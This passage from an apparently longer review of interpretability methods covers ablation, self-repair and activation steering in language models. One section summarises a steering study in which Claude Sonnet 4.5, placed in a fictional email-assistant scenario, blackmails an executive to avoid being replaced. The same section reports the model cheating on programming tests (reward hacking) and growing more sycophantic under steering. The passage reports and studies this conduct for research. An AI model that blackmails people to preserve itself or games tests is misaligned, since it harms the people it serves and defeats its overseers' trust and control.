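This reply seems right, and it means causal tracing can still describe how a model normally recalls a fact. But it undermines a common way of checking such descriptions. Hase and colleagues list many studies in which researchers located a behaviour, changed the part they had identified, and took the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. If ROME succeeds at almost every layer, its success at the traced layer is very weak evidence that the fact is stored there. A study would also need to show that the same change works less well elsewhere. Similarly, retraining a few layers might stop a model from flattering people about their poems even if those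 layers had no special role in the flattery.

In unlearning, location also matters because an edit in the wrong place may leave the fact in the network. When Lee and colleagues changed the other neurons, the output vectors in which they had planted the facts stayed exactly as they were, so the new changes may have cancelled the facts' effects rather than erased them. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) raises a related concern about edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching. These methods favour parts with a strong effect on the output, but those parts may only extract a fact that earlier MLPs have already looked up. If the fact is still in the residual stream, someone could find another way to extract it. The paper therefore argues for editing the MLPs that do the lookup, which its researchers identified partly with probes.

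Testing that argument requires knowing where the facts are, independently of the localisation method being tested. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing two methods' choices shows only whether they agree. Its testbed, like Lee and colleagues' experiment, fixes the location before the model is trained on the facts, but does so for individual weights rather than whole neurons. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method has changed the weights that hold a fact, as well as whether the model has stopped outputting it.

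## Removing units and watching what fails

Researchers can plant an invented fact in neurons of their choice, as Lee and colleagues did, but nobody knows how to plant grammar or arithmetic. To locate broad abilities like these, researchers often use the oldest method in neurology, looking at what fails after damage. The damage is much more precise than a brain injury because researchers can remove any exact set of units and put them back afterwards. Deciding what counts as removing a unit is harder, as is working out why a task failed or why it didn't.

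### What to put in a unit's place

A unit in a running network always has some value, so removing its contribution means giving it a different value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and the model is reading "The keys on the table". Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, say 5. Replacement ablation, which is activation patching used to disrupt the model's behaviour, sets it to 4, its value when the model reads "The key on the table".

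Mean ablation removes the information about grammatical number but keeps the neuron's usual level of activity. Zero ablation also removes that usual level, which later layers may depend on regardless of the subject. Replacement ablation supplies wrong information, so the model may write "is" even if it could have produced the correct verb without this neuron.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) argue against zero ablation in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*. Activations are seldom zero, so setting them to zero can put a network into a state it never normally enters, and it may fail the task for that reason alone. Mean ablation can cause a milder form of this problem, since the neuron in the example is never at its mean of 5. Replacement values taken from real inputs are at least values the network produces, but the combination of old and new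 values may still be unusual.

Zeroing a useful part can even make it look harmful. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a part often shrinks the stream, so dividing by the smaller size leaves everything else larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes an attention head that normally raised the score of the correct next word, but zeroing it sometimes raised that score further. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose, and zero and the average can be very different doses for the same unit.

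### Random controls and double dissociations

Removing enough units will break any network, so researchers also remove an equal number of random units for comparison. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 5,228 neurons associated with parts of speech, about 1.1% of the model's total, changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time.

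Disturbing random units sometimes has much the same effect as disturbing chosen ones. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared damaged models with people who have aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows brain damage. The models reproduced the patients' overall pattern of errors both when the researchers disturbed units chosen by a language test and when they disturbed random sets of the same size. The resemblance is therefore little evidence of what the chosen units do.

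Matching the number of units may not be enough if ablation changes the chosen units more than the random ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a study of neurons specific to one language, addresses this with a control that shifts random neurons in the same layers by the same amount, relative to each neuron's normal variation. This did about 1% as much damage as shifting the chosen neurons.

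A random control can show that some units matter more than others, but those units might matter for everything. Suppose removing part A lowers a model's grammar score from 90% to 60% and leaves its arithmetic score at 90%. Part A may be specific to grammar, or the grammar test may just be more sensitive to any kind of damage. Suppose removing part B then lowers arithmetic to 60% and leaves grammar at 90%. Sensitivity can't explain both results, because grammar would have to be more fragile than arithmetic in the first case and less fragile in the second. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

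A double dissociation requires each removal to hurt its own target more than the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports removing neurons selective for Chinese or for English from 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model. A combined test, which adds the selectivity of the two removals, was also positive in every model, but a sum can be positive because of one large term. If removing the Chinese neurons hurts Chinese by 0.9 more than English, and removing the English neurons hurts English by 0.1 *less* than Chinese, the sum is still 0.8. The study describes the Chinese half of its result as the robust one, so the combined test probably makes the double dissociation look stronger than it is.

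### A brain-scanning test applied to language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language units with the same localizer that neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 such units. For each unit, they compared the size of its activations in the two conditions using Welch's t-test:

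$$t=\frac{m_S-m_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_N$ are the average sizes for sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.0 and both variances are 0.6, $t$ is about 2.8. If both variances are instead 0.06, $t$ is about 8.9. A unit can therefore have a high $t$ even if its responses to sentences and non-words differ only slightly, as long as the difference is consistent.

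The researchers removed the highest-scoring language units, between 0.125% and 1% of all units, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of other units, drawn at random three times. They tested ten models on three language benchmarks. Removing the top 0.125% lowered the average score from 73.3 to 61.0, and removing the top 1% lowered it to 44.8. Removing a random 1% lowered it only to 70.9. After losing its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". After losing random units, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog.

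The same approach worked much less well for other abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard sums with easy ones, then tested the models on multiple-choice maths problems. Only three of ten models showed signs of specialised units. Phi-3.5-Mini's score fell from 40.3% to 32.1% when its reasoning units were removed, but rose to 41.6% when random units were removed instead. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 37.8% to 35.7% without its reasoning units and to 36.0% without random ones, so the chosen units were hardly more important than random ones.

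Some of these models could barely solve the reasoning problems even with all their units intact. Falcon-7B scored 24.8% on problems with four possible answers, where guessing would get 25%. Failing to find reasoning units in such a model is almost no evidence about how reasoning is organised.

For social inference, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs, maps or signs. Four of the ten models showed specialisation. Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the relevant areas in a human brain, but when there are over 100,000 units to choose from, many will respond differently to two such small sets by chance. The researchers suggest that the small number of stories may explain why the units selected for social inference were scattered across the layers.

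### Damage to something every task needs

In people, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic and reasoning about other minds largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are different. Without its language units, a model can't process the question, so it fails every task posed in words. Their result is therefore at most half of a double dissociation. On a benchmark that involves picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, removing the language units cut Gemma-7B's score from 81.8% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. That score would be expected whether the model had lost only its grammar or had stopped working altogether.

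Hanna and colleagues think general breakdown is a real possibility. Language models have a few outlier units whose activations are up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. A localizer that selects units by differences in activation size is likely to pick them, and disturbing them severely damages the model whatever they represent. Even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model.

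In a control experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues, removing a random 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units hardly changed its score on a syntax benchmark, but removing a random 1% lowered the score from 80.2% to 65.9%. Perhaps one of the three random draws included a unit that the whole model depends on.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for units whose removal makes a model fail. They added noise to the model's input, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and then zeroed them one after another until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose at least tenfold. Across 21 models, this often took fewer than ten units. Zeroing five units in Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.9 to about 1.5 million.

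When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 74% with one critical unit zeroed and 46% with two, then fell abruptly to 0.0005% with three. With all three zeroed, the model also failed at everything else, so the result doesn't show that these units store capital cities. Someone who had tested only this question might think it does, and a random control would seem to confirm it, since zeroing three random units would almost certainly have no effect.

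Matching control units for activation size might not help, because Qin and colleagues report that their critical units are not simply the ones with unusually large activations. Testing many tasks, including ones the removal should not affect, is the better safeguard.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale. They used 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Many of the tasks have not been tried in a brain scanner, so some of the assignments to domains are informed guesses. The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters and did well on most of the tasks, so they had abilities that removing units could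 impair.

Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or a story about someone taking credit for another person's work and one about someone helping with a flat tyre. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to pick the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

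They then compared the lists for every pair of tasks, dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, which means two such tasks shared about 23% of their neurons. For tasks in different domains, the overlap averaged 3.0%, which means they shared about 6%. Two random lists of this length would have an overlap of only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would predict.

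Overlap only shows which neurons the method picked, so the researchers also tested their effects. They took the neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model did a different task, using the values from the other prompt in that task's pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones. (Averaging the six models' separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7.)

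The table gives the results by domain. The last two columns are the two directions of the test across domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within / across domains | Accuracy drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop these neurons cause in other domains | Drop other domains' neurons cause here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
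| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the overall average because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. Many of its tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the average drop from 25.9 to about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between effects within and across domains was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

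Language and formal reasoning come close to a textbook double dissociation. Han and colleagues also give a free-writing example, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons zeroed, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With its physical-reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions, such as that the aged band would return more closely to its original length. This is a single example, and it required zeroing 5% of the neurons rather than 0.1%.

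#### Replacing activity and removing it

Like any patching, replacement ablation misses whatever the two prompts have in common. This matters most when neurons from one domain are ablated during a task from another. If a language neuron has an activation of 3 for both "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", swapping the values changes nothing, even if arithmetic depends on that neuron. Some of the small effects across domains could therefore be due to the method.

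Han and colleagues largely address this worry by testing other kinds of ablation, though only in Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons does remove that 3, and it lowered performance by 0.7 points on tasks in other domains, compared with 8.5 points on other language tasks. The pattern was similar in the other domains and with mean ablation.

These tests also show how much the models could do without the chosen neurons. Replacing the activity of formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points in this model, but mean ablation lowered it by only 8.0 and zeroing by 6.2. Han and colleagues expected replacement to have a larger effect because it actively misleads the model. The gap suggests that replacing these neurons' activity can easily cause wrong answers, but that the model can often answer correctly without them.

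#### Weak models and similar words

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, which might be enough to make their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues checked this by repeating the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but failed at reasoning, usually because it preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. It showed a weak version of the pattern that mostly disappeared without the language tasks. This suggests that the task materials alone don't produce the four groups. However, the smallest main model is almost 200 times larger than GPT-2, so a large model that failed the tasks would be a better comparison.

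In a second check, the researchers measured how similar the prompts were. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the meaning or wording of their prompts scored at most 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers accounted for prompt similarity. The size of this effect was 0.38 to 0.47 with three simple word-based measures of similarity, but 0.14 with the measure that best captured the meaning of whole sentences. Similar meaning therefore probably explains a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

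### Evidence for a more distributed organisation

Hanna and colleagues had asked a similar question about five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and got a less clear answer. They compared formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that preserves the behaviour. They replaced the activity on every connection outside the circuit with activity from another prompt, and required the circuit to keep at least 85% of the model's performance. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, which removing it would not test.

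Circuits for formal tasks overlapped less with one another than a single language region would lead us to expect. Their median overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Every circuit contained every MLP in the model, which Hanna and colleagues call a shared "MLP backbone", but leaving out what all the circuits had in common hardly changed the typical overlap.

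The two kinds of task looked more distinct when the researchers ran one task with another task's circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully corrupted one. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when one was formal and the other functional, depending on which task supplied the circuit. All these scores are low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate group.

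The studies used different models and tasks, but their results probably also differ partly because they counted different amounts of the network. Han and colleagues looked at the top 0.1% of neurons, whereas a circuit has to include nearly everything a task needs. In their data, tasks in the same domain overlapped 4.3 times as much as tasks in different domains at the 0.1% cut-off, but only 1.4 times as much at 5%. Removing the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B also lowered accuracy on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. A network may therefore have a small number of fairly specialised neurons in addition to a large part that many tasks share. Closely related tasks can share specialised units too, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports for several kinds of grammatical agreement.

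Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found an even more distributed organisation in three Llama models. They pruned the models to estimate which modules (larger blocks of weights) mattered for which datasets, and linked the datasets to the cognitive skills they require. They then looked for communities, groups whose members are more closely connected to one another than to the rest. The communities of modules had distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group by standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition. They compare this "weak-localization" to the brains of birds and small mammals, which they describe as having specialised modules that rely heavily on interaction between regions.

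They also trained the models further on particular skills. Training only the modules associated with a skill changed the weights more than training the same number of random modules, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the modules worked best. The best part of a model to change need not be the part it normally uses for a skill, as Hase and colleagues found when they edited facts, so this result is compatible with Han and colleagues' findings. The pruning results are harder to reconcile with Han and colleagues' four domains, but a module is much larger than a neuron and could easily contain several kinds of specialised neurons.

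### When removing an important part does nothing

Removing an important part can also make it look useless. Suppose two heads each detect that the user hopes for praise, and each would raise the score of the word "wonderful" by 3 points. If the heads contribute $a$ and $b$, a later part passes on only the larger value, $\max(a,b)$. Removing either head alone therefore still leaves the score raised by 3 points.

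| Heads removed | $a$ | $b$ | Boost to "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, removing either head alone has no effect. Someone who removed one head and then the other would credit everything to whichever they removed second. Testing pairs solves the problem here, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, and three or more parts may share a job.

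*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a search that takes less computation. The method first removes the known circuit for a behaviour, then looks for parts that seemed weak before but now matter. Similar reasoning applies to the mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, in which only silencing both halves of the motor-planning area revealed that each was a backup for the other.

#### Self-repair

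Both heads in the example are always active, but in real models a backup may do little until another component fails. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer. In their main examples, an attention layer a little further on contributed more than before. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

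Some of the compensation came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that word was missing. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of self-repair. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns to cope without them.

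Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with how much the score fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every ablation effect by three, would therefore not work.

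Possibly 30% of this repair came from the rescaling step that also complicates zero ablation. If $S$ is the scale of the residual stream before the removal and $S'$ its scale afterwards, the score of the correct word changes by

$$\Delta=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}$$

where $L$ is the original score and $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own contribution, when no other part responds. Suppose $L$ is 12, the head contributed 0.5, and its removal makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. A 2% change in scale has made up almost half of the loss, although no other part has taken over the head's job.

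Compensation can also change as damage accumulates. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, from the small model Pythia-410M. The backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words had almost stopped doing so by the tenth removal. Reducing suppression further could therefore have done little to offset more damage.

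#### Selective units that do little

Removing the unit that responds most selectively may have little effect on performance, even when no other unit takes over its role. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, a 2022 study of four image-recognition networks, tested the units that linear probes rated most important. These were highly selective, meaning they responded much more to some kinds of image than to others. Removing them caused only small losses in performance, and only in some cases. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the loss better than selectivity alone.

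A highly selective neuron can have little influence, because a neuron's effect on later layers depends on the size of its activation as well as on its output weights. For example, a neuron that activates only for pictures of dogs, but only at 0.01, is perfectly selective and may have almost no effect. A neuron with an activation of 5 for dogs and 4 for everything else is a poor dog detector, but it may matter a great deal, including for tasks that have nothing to do with dogs.

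#### Sudden and permanent damage

Experiments on zebra finches show that removal can mislead in both directions in the same animal. According to Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, which makes the region look essential. But after permanent damage to the same region, the song gets worse and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so some of the immediate failure comes from those circuits rather than from the loss of the region's own function.

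Ablation in a network is more like temporarily silencing a brain area than permanently damaging it, because the weights stay fixed and the model can adjust only through self-repair. To imitate permanent damage, a researcher would have to keep the part switched off and train the model further. If a model stopped flattering people when it lost a head, then started again after a little training on unrelated text, the head would not be necessary for flattery, though it might still be the part that the undamaged model uses.

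## Adding activity to change behaviour

Researchers can also add activity instead of removing it, to see whether a behaviour appears. Steering with persona vectors showed that added activity can make a model flatter people. It is less clear whether the model's ordinary flattery arises in the same way.

### How steering works

To steer a model, an experimenter chooses a layer and replaces its activations $h$ with

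$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the activations are (2, 1), the direction is (1, 0) and the strength is 3, the result is (5, 1). A strength of −3 would give (−1, 1). The later layers then compute as usual.

The strength means little unless one also knows the length of $v$. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds vectors for various concepts to the model Gemma 3 27B at a strength of 4. This sounds modest, but the vectors have an average length of 4,664, so a typical addition is over 18,000 long. A more comparable measure expresses the addition as a fraction $c$ of the length of the residual stream:

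$$h'=h+c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The way researchers scale steering vectors can create a false finding. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steering with unscaled vectors seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. But the vectors' length varied between 12% and 27% of the stream's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the steering strength was not comparable across models. When the researchers scaled the vectors, and chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts, they found no significant trend, though a moderate one is still possible. Stronger steering worked better only up to a point, after which the output deteriorated.

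Adding a vector to activations changes both their length and their direction. Adding (5, 0) to (3, 4) gives (8, 4), which increases the length from 5 to about 8.9. Shrinking the result back to length 5 gives roughly (4.5, 2.2), which keeps the new direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) uses comparisons like this to separate the two effects.

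The nearest equivalent in neuroscience is electrical stimulation. In 1990, William Newsome's group trained monkeys to judge which way a field of dots was moving, then passed a weak current through a cluster of cells that responded most to one direction of motion. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction. In steering, too, the experimenter infers from a recording what the activity represents, then adds more of it. A current also excites whatever else is near the electrode, whereas steering changes only the numbers the experimenter chooses. Both methods can push the system into a state it would never reach by itself.

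### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues), which Anthropic published in April 2026, is an unusually detailed steering study. The researchers looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether those representations influence the model's behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

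The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion or its synonyms. Writing 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion would make 205,200 stories. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from the average for that emotion. The vector for "desperate" therefore represents how desperate stories differ from emotional stories in general.

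#### Checks for confounds

These vectors also responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which the activations varied, enough to explain half of the variance. They removed these directions from every emotion vector. For example, if an emotion vector is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 4). The main findings also held without this step.

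The vectors were most active on passages about the matching emotion in large collections of other text. In one test, a user mentioned taking a painkiller, and the researchers changed only the dose. As it rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, so the vectors were not just detecting emotional words. The researchers also checked whether the vectors contained the stories' plots by steering the model with them and asking it, "What just happened?" The model didn't invent events from the stories, though its tone sometimes changed.

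Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main differences among the vectors roughly matched two dimensions psychologists use for human emotions, pleasantness and intensity. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found much the same arrangement in Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. But much of the arrangement was already present in the word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, and at least 52% of the vectors responded most strongly to tokens with no conceptual content. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence about what the vectors do, and Sofroniew and colleagues treat it mainly as a sanity check.

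#### Preferences between activities

The first major test of cause and effect concerned the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, including "be trusted with something important to someone" and helping to defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders (4,032 questions), and converted the choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

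They then recorded the activation of each emotion vector while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

The steering experiment split the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector only at the tokens describing activities in one group. The vector was added across the middle layers, scaled to half the residual stream's average length. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

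The researchers repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The correlation between a vector's natural activity and preference predicted the effect of steering with that vector ($r=0.85$). This is the study's best evidence that the model uses these representations, because if steering merely confused the model, its effects would be unlikely to follow the order the recordings predicted.

However, these 35 tests were not independent. Vectors for more pleasant emotions tended to correlate more positively with preference ($r=0.76$, with pleasantness rated by a language model). Much of the result could therefore come from a single direction running from bad to good, with "hostile" near one end and "blissful" near the other.

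The strength of the steering is a bigger concern. Without steering, the activities' scores on the "blissful" vector ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like the scores in some of the study's other tests, a strength of 0.5 is almost nine times the width of that range. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while adding "blissful" at 0.3, its answer called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its answer omitted the fraud and described brightening someone's day. Some of the change in preferences may therefore have occurred because the model was no longer responding to the actual options. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering can have this effect.

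They also repeated the experiment at different layers with the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors. Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, which recording alone would not have shown, because the correlations with preference were about the same throughout the model.

#### Blackmail and cheating

The next experiments used much weaker steering, with strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

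A second set of experiments was about reward hacking, which here means passing a programming task's tests without properly solving the task. In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. It could cheat by using a formula that happened to work for the lists in the tests. The table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and this task.

| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the summing task |
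|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives 22% as the rate across several scenarios rather than one. Across all seven programming tasks, changing the amount of "desperate" activity added from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

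Other emotion vectors had different effects at similar strengths, so the results were not due to disturbance alone. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat. A lower blackmail rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean better behaviour.

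The vectors might work fairly superficially. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that steering along emotional directions directly changes the probability of certain words. The "desperate" vector does raise the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and once the model has written a few of these, the rest of its reasoning might follow their tone. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) fits with this idea, reporting that vectors for mathematical concepts, unlike those for emotions, are nearly perpendicular to the directions that make a model write about the concept. They also steer the model only within a narrow range of strengths.

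But this can't easily explain all of the cheating. When the researchers added "desperate" during the summing task, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text. Subtracting "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts as well as cheating.

#### Sycophancy and the study's limits

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used conversations in which users made unlikely claims or pressed the model to change its answer. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people. With "loving" added at 0.1, it encouraged the user not to fear their gift. An experimenter who measured only blackmail and cheating would have concluded that adding "calm" was a clear improvement.

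Sofroniew and colleagues expect blackmail and reward hacking to involve many interacting representations, not just these vectors. They think the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories. The vectors also seem to represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting state of the assistant, though the researchers can't rule out separate representations specific to the assistant.

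The evidence from other models is stronger for the recordings than for the steering. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded. The correlation with steering effects was stronger in magnitude than in the original study, at 0.962, but Hong reports that steering's effect on behaviour differed notably from the original.

The comparison with human emotion is also uncertain. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), human emotions have variable neural signatures, so the model may differ from a brain in having a consistent vector for each emotion.

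### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Even if steering reliably changes a behaviour, that may be weak evidence of where the behaviour normally comes from. Wang and Veitch demonstrated this problem in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), using inference-time intervention, a steering method that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023.

They studied Alpaca-7B, a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Their data came from TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. The original method has four steps:

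1. Record the output of every head, a list of 128 numbers, when the model reads true answers and when it reads false ones.
2. Train a probe on each head to tell the two apart, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, take the difference of means between true and false answers as a direction $u$. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's activations along it.
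4. Add $\alpha\sigma u$ to the head's output at every token while the model writes its answer.

Multiplying by $\sigma$ adds more to heads whose activity normally varies more. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 for one head and 2 for another, a strength of 10 means adding 2 to the first and 20 to the second.

Wang and Veitch scored answers by multiplying a measure of truthfulness by a measure of informativeness, because a model could avoid false statements by giving uninformative answers. They compared the 16 chosen heads with 16 random sets of the same size. Steering the chosen heads worked much better ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$), and steering the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

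This is weaker evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness than many researchers would take it to be, because the same recordings determined both which heads to steer and how to steer them. If a head's activity barely differs between true and false answers, the direction calculated from it will be mostly noise. Steering that head could then fail even if a better edit to it would succeed.

#### Finding the best edit at each location

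Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits directly. They used pairs of true and false answers, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and minimised

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)/\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)/\pi_0(y^-)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer in the original model and $\pi$ is its probability after the edit. This rewards making the true answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a target set by $\tau$. When $\tau$ is 0.5, for example, the target is to multiply the odds of the true answer by about 2.7.

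The edit changes what a layer's attention heads add to the residual stream $r$:

$$r'=r+(a\cdot o)\,Wb$$

Here $o$ is the combined output of the layer's heads, and $W$ is the matrix that converts it into an addition to the stream. The learned list $b$ specifies what to add, and the learned list $a$ sets how much to add at each token. Wang and Veitch confine the edit to certain heads by setting the entries of $b$ for all other heads to zero.

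Tuning the whole model in this way gave nearly perfect answers on both measures. Editing only the 16 heads chosen by the probes worked about as well. By itself, this result would have made the case for those heads look even stronger.

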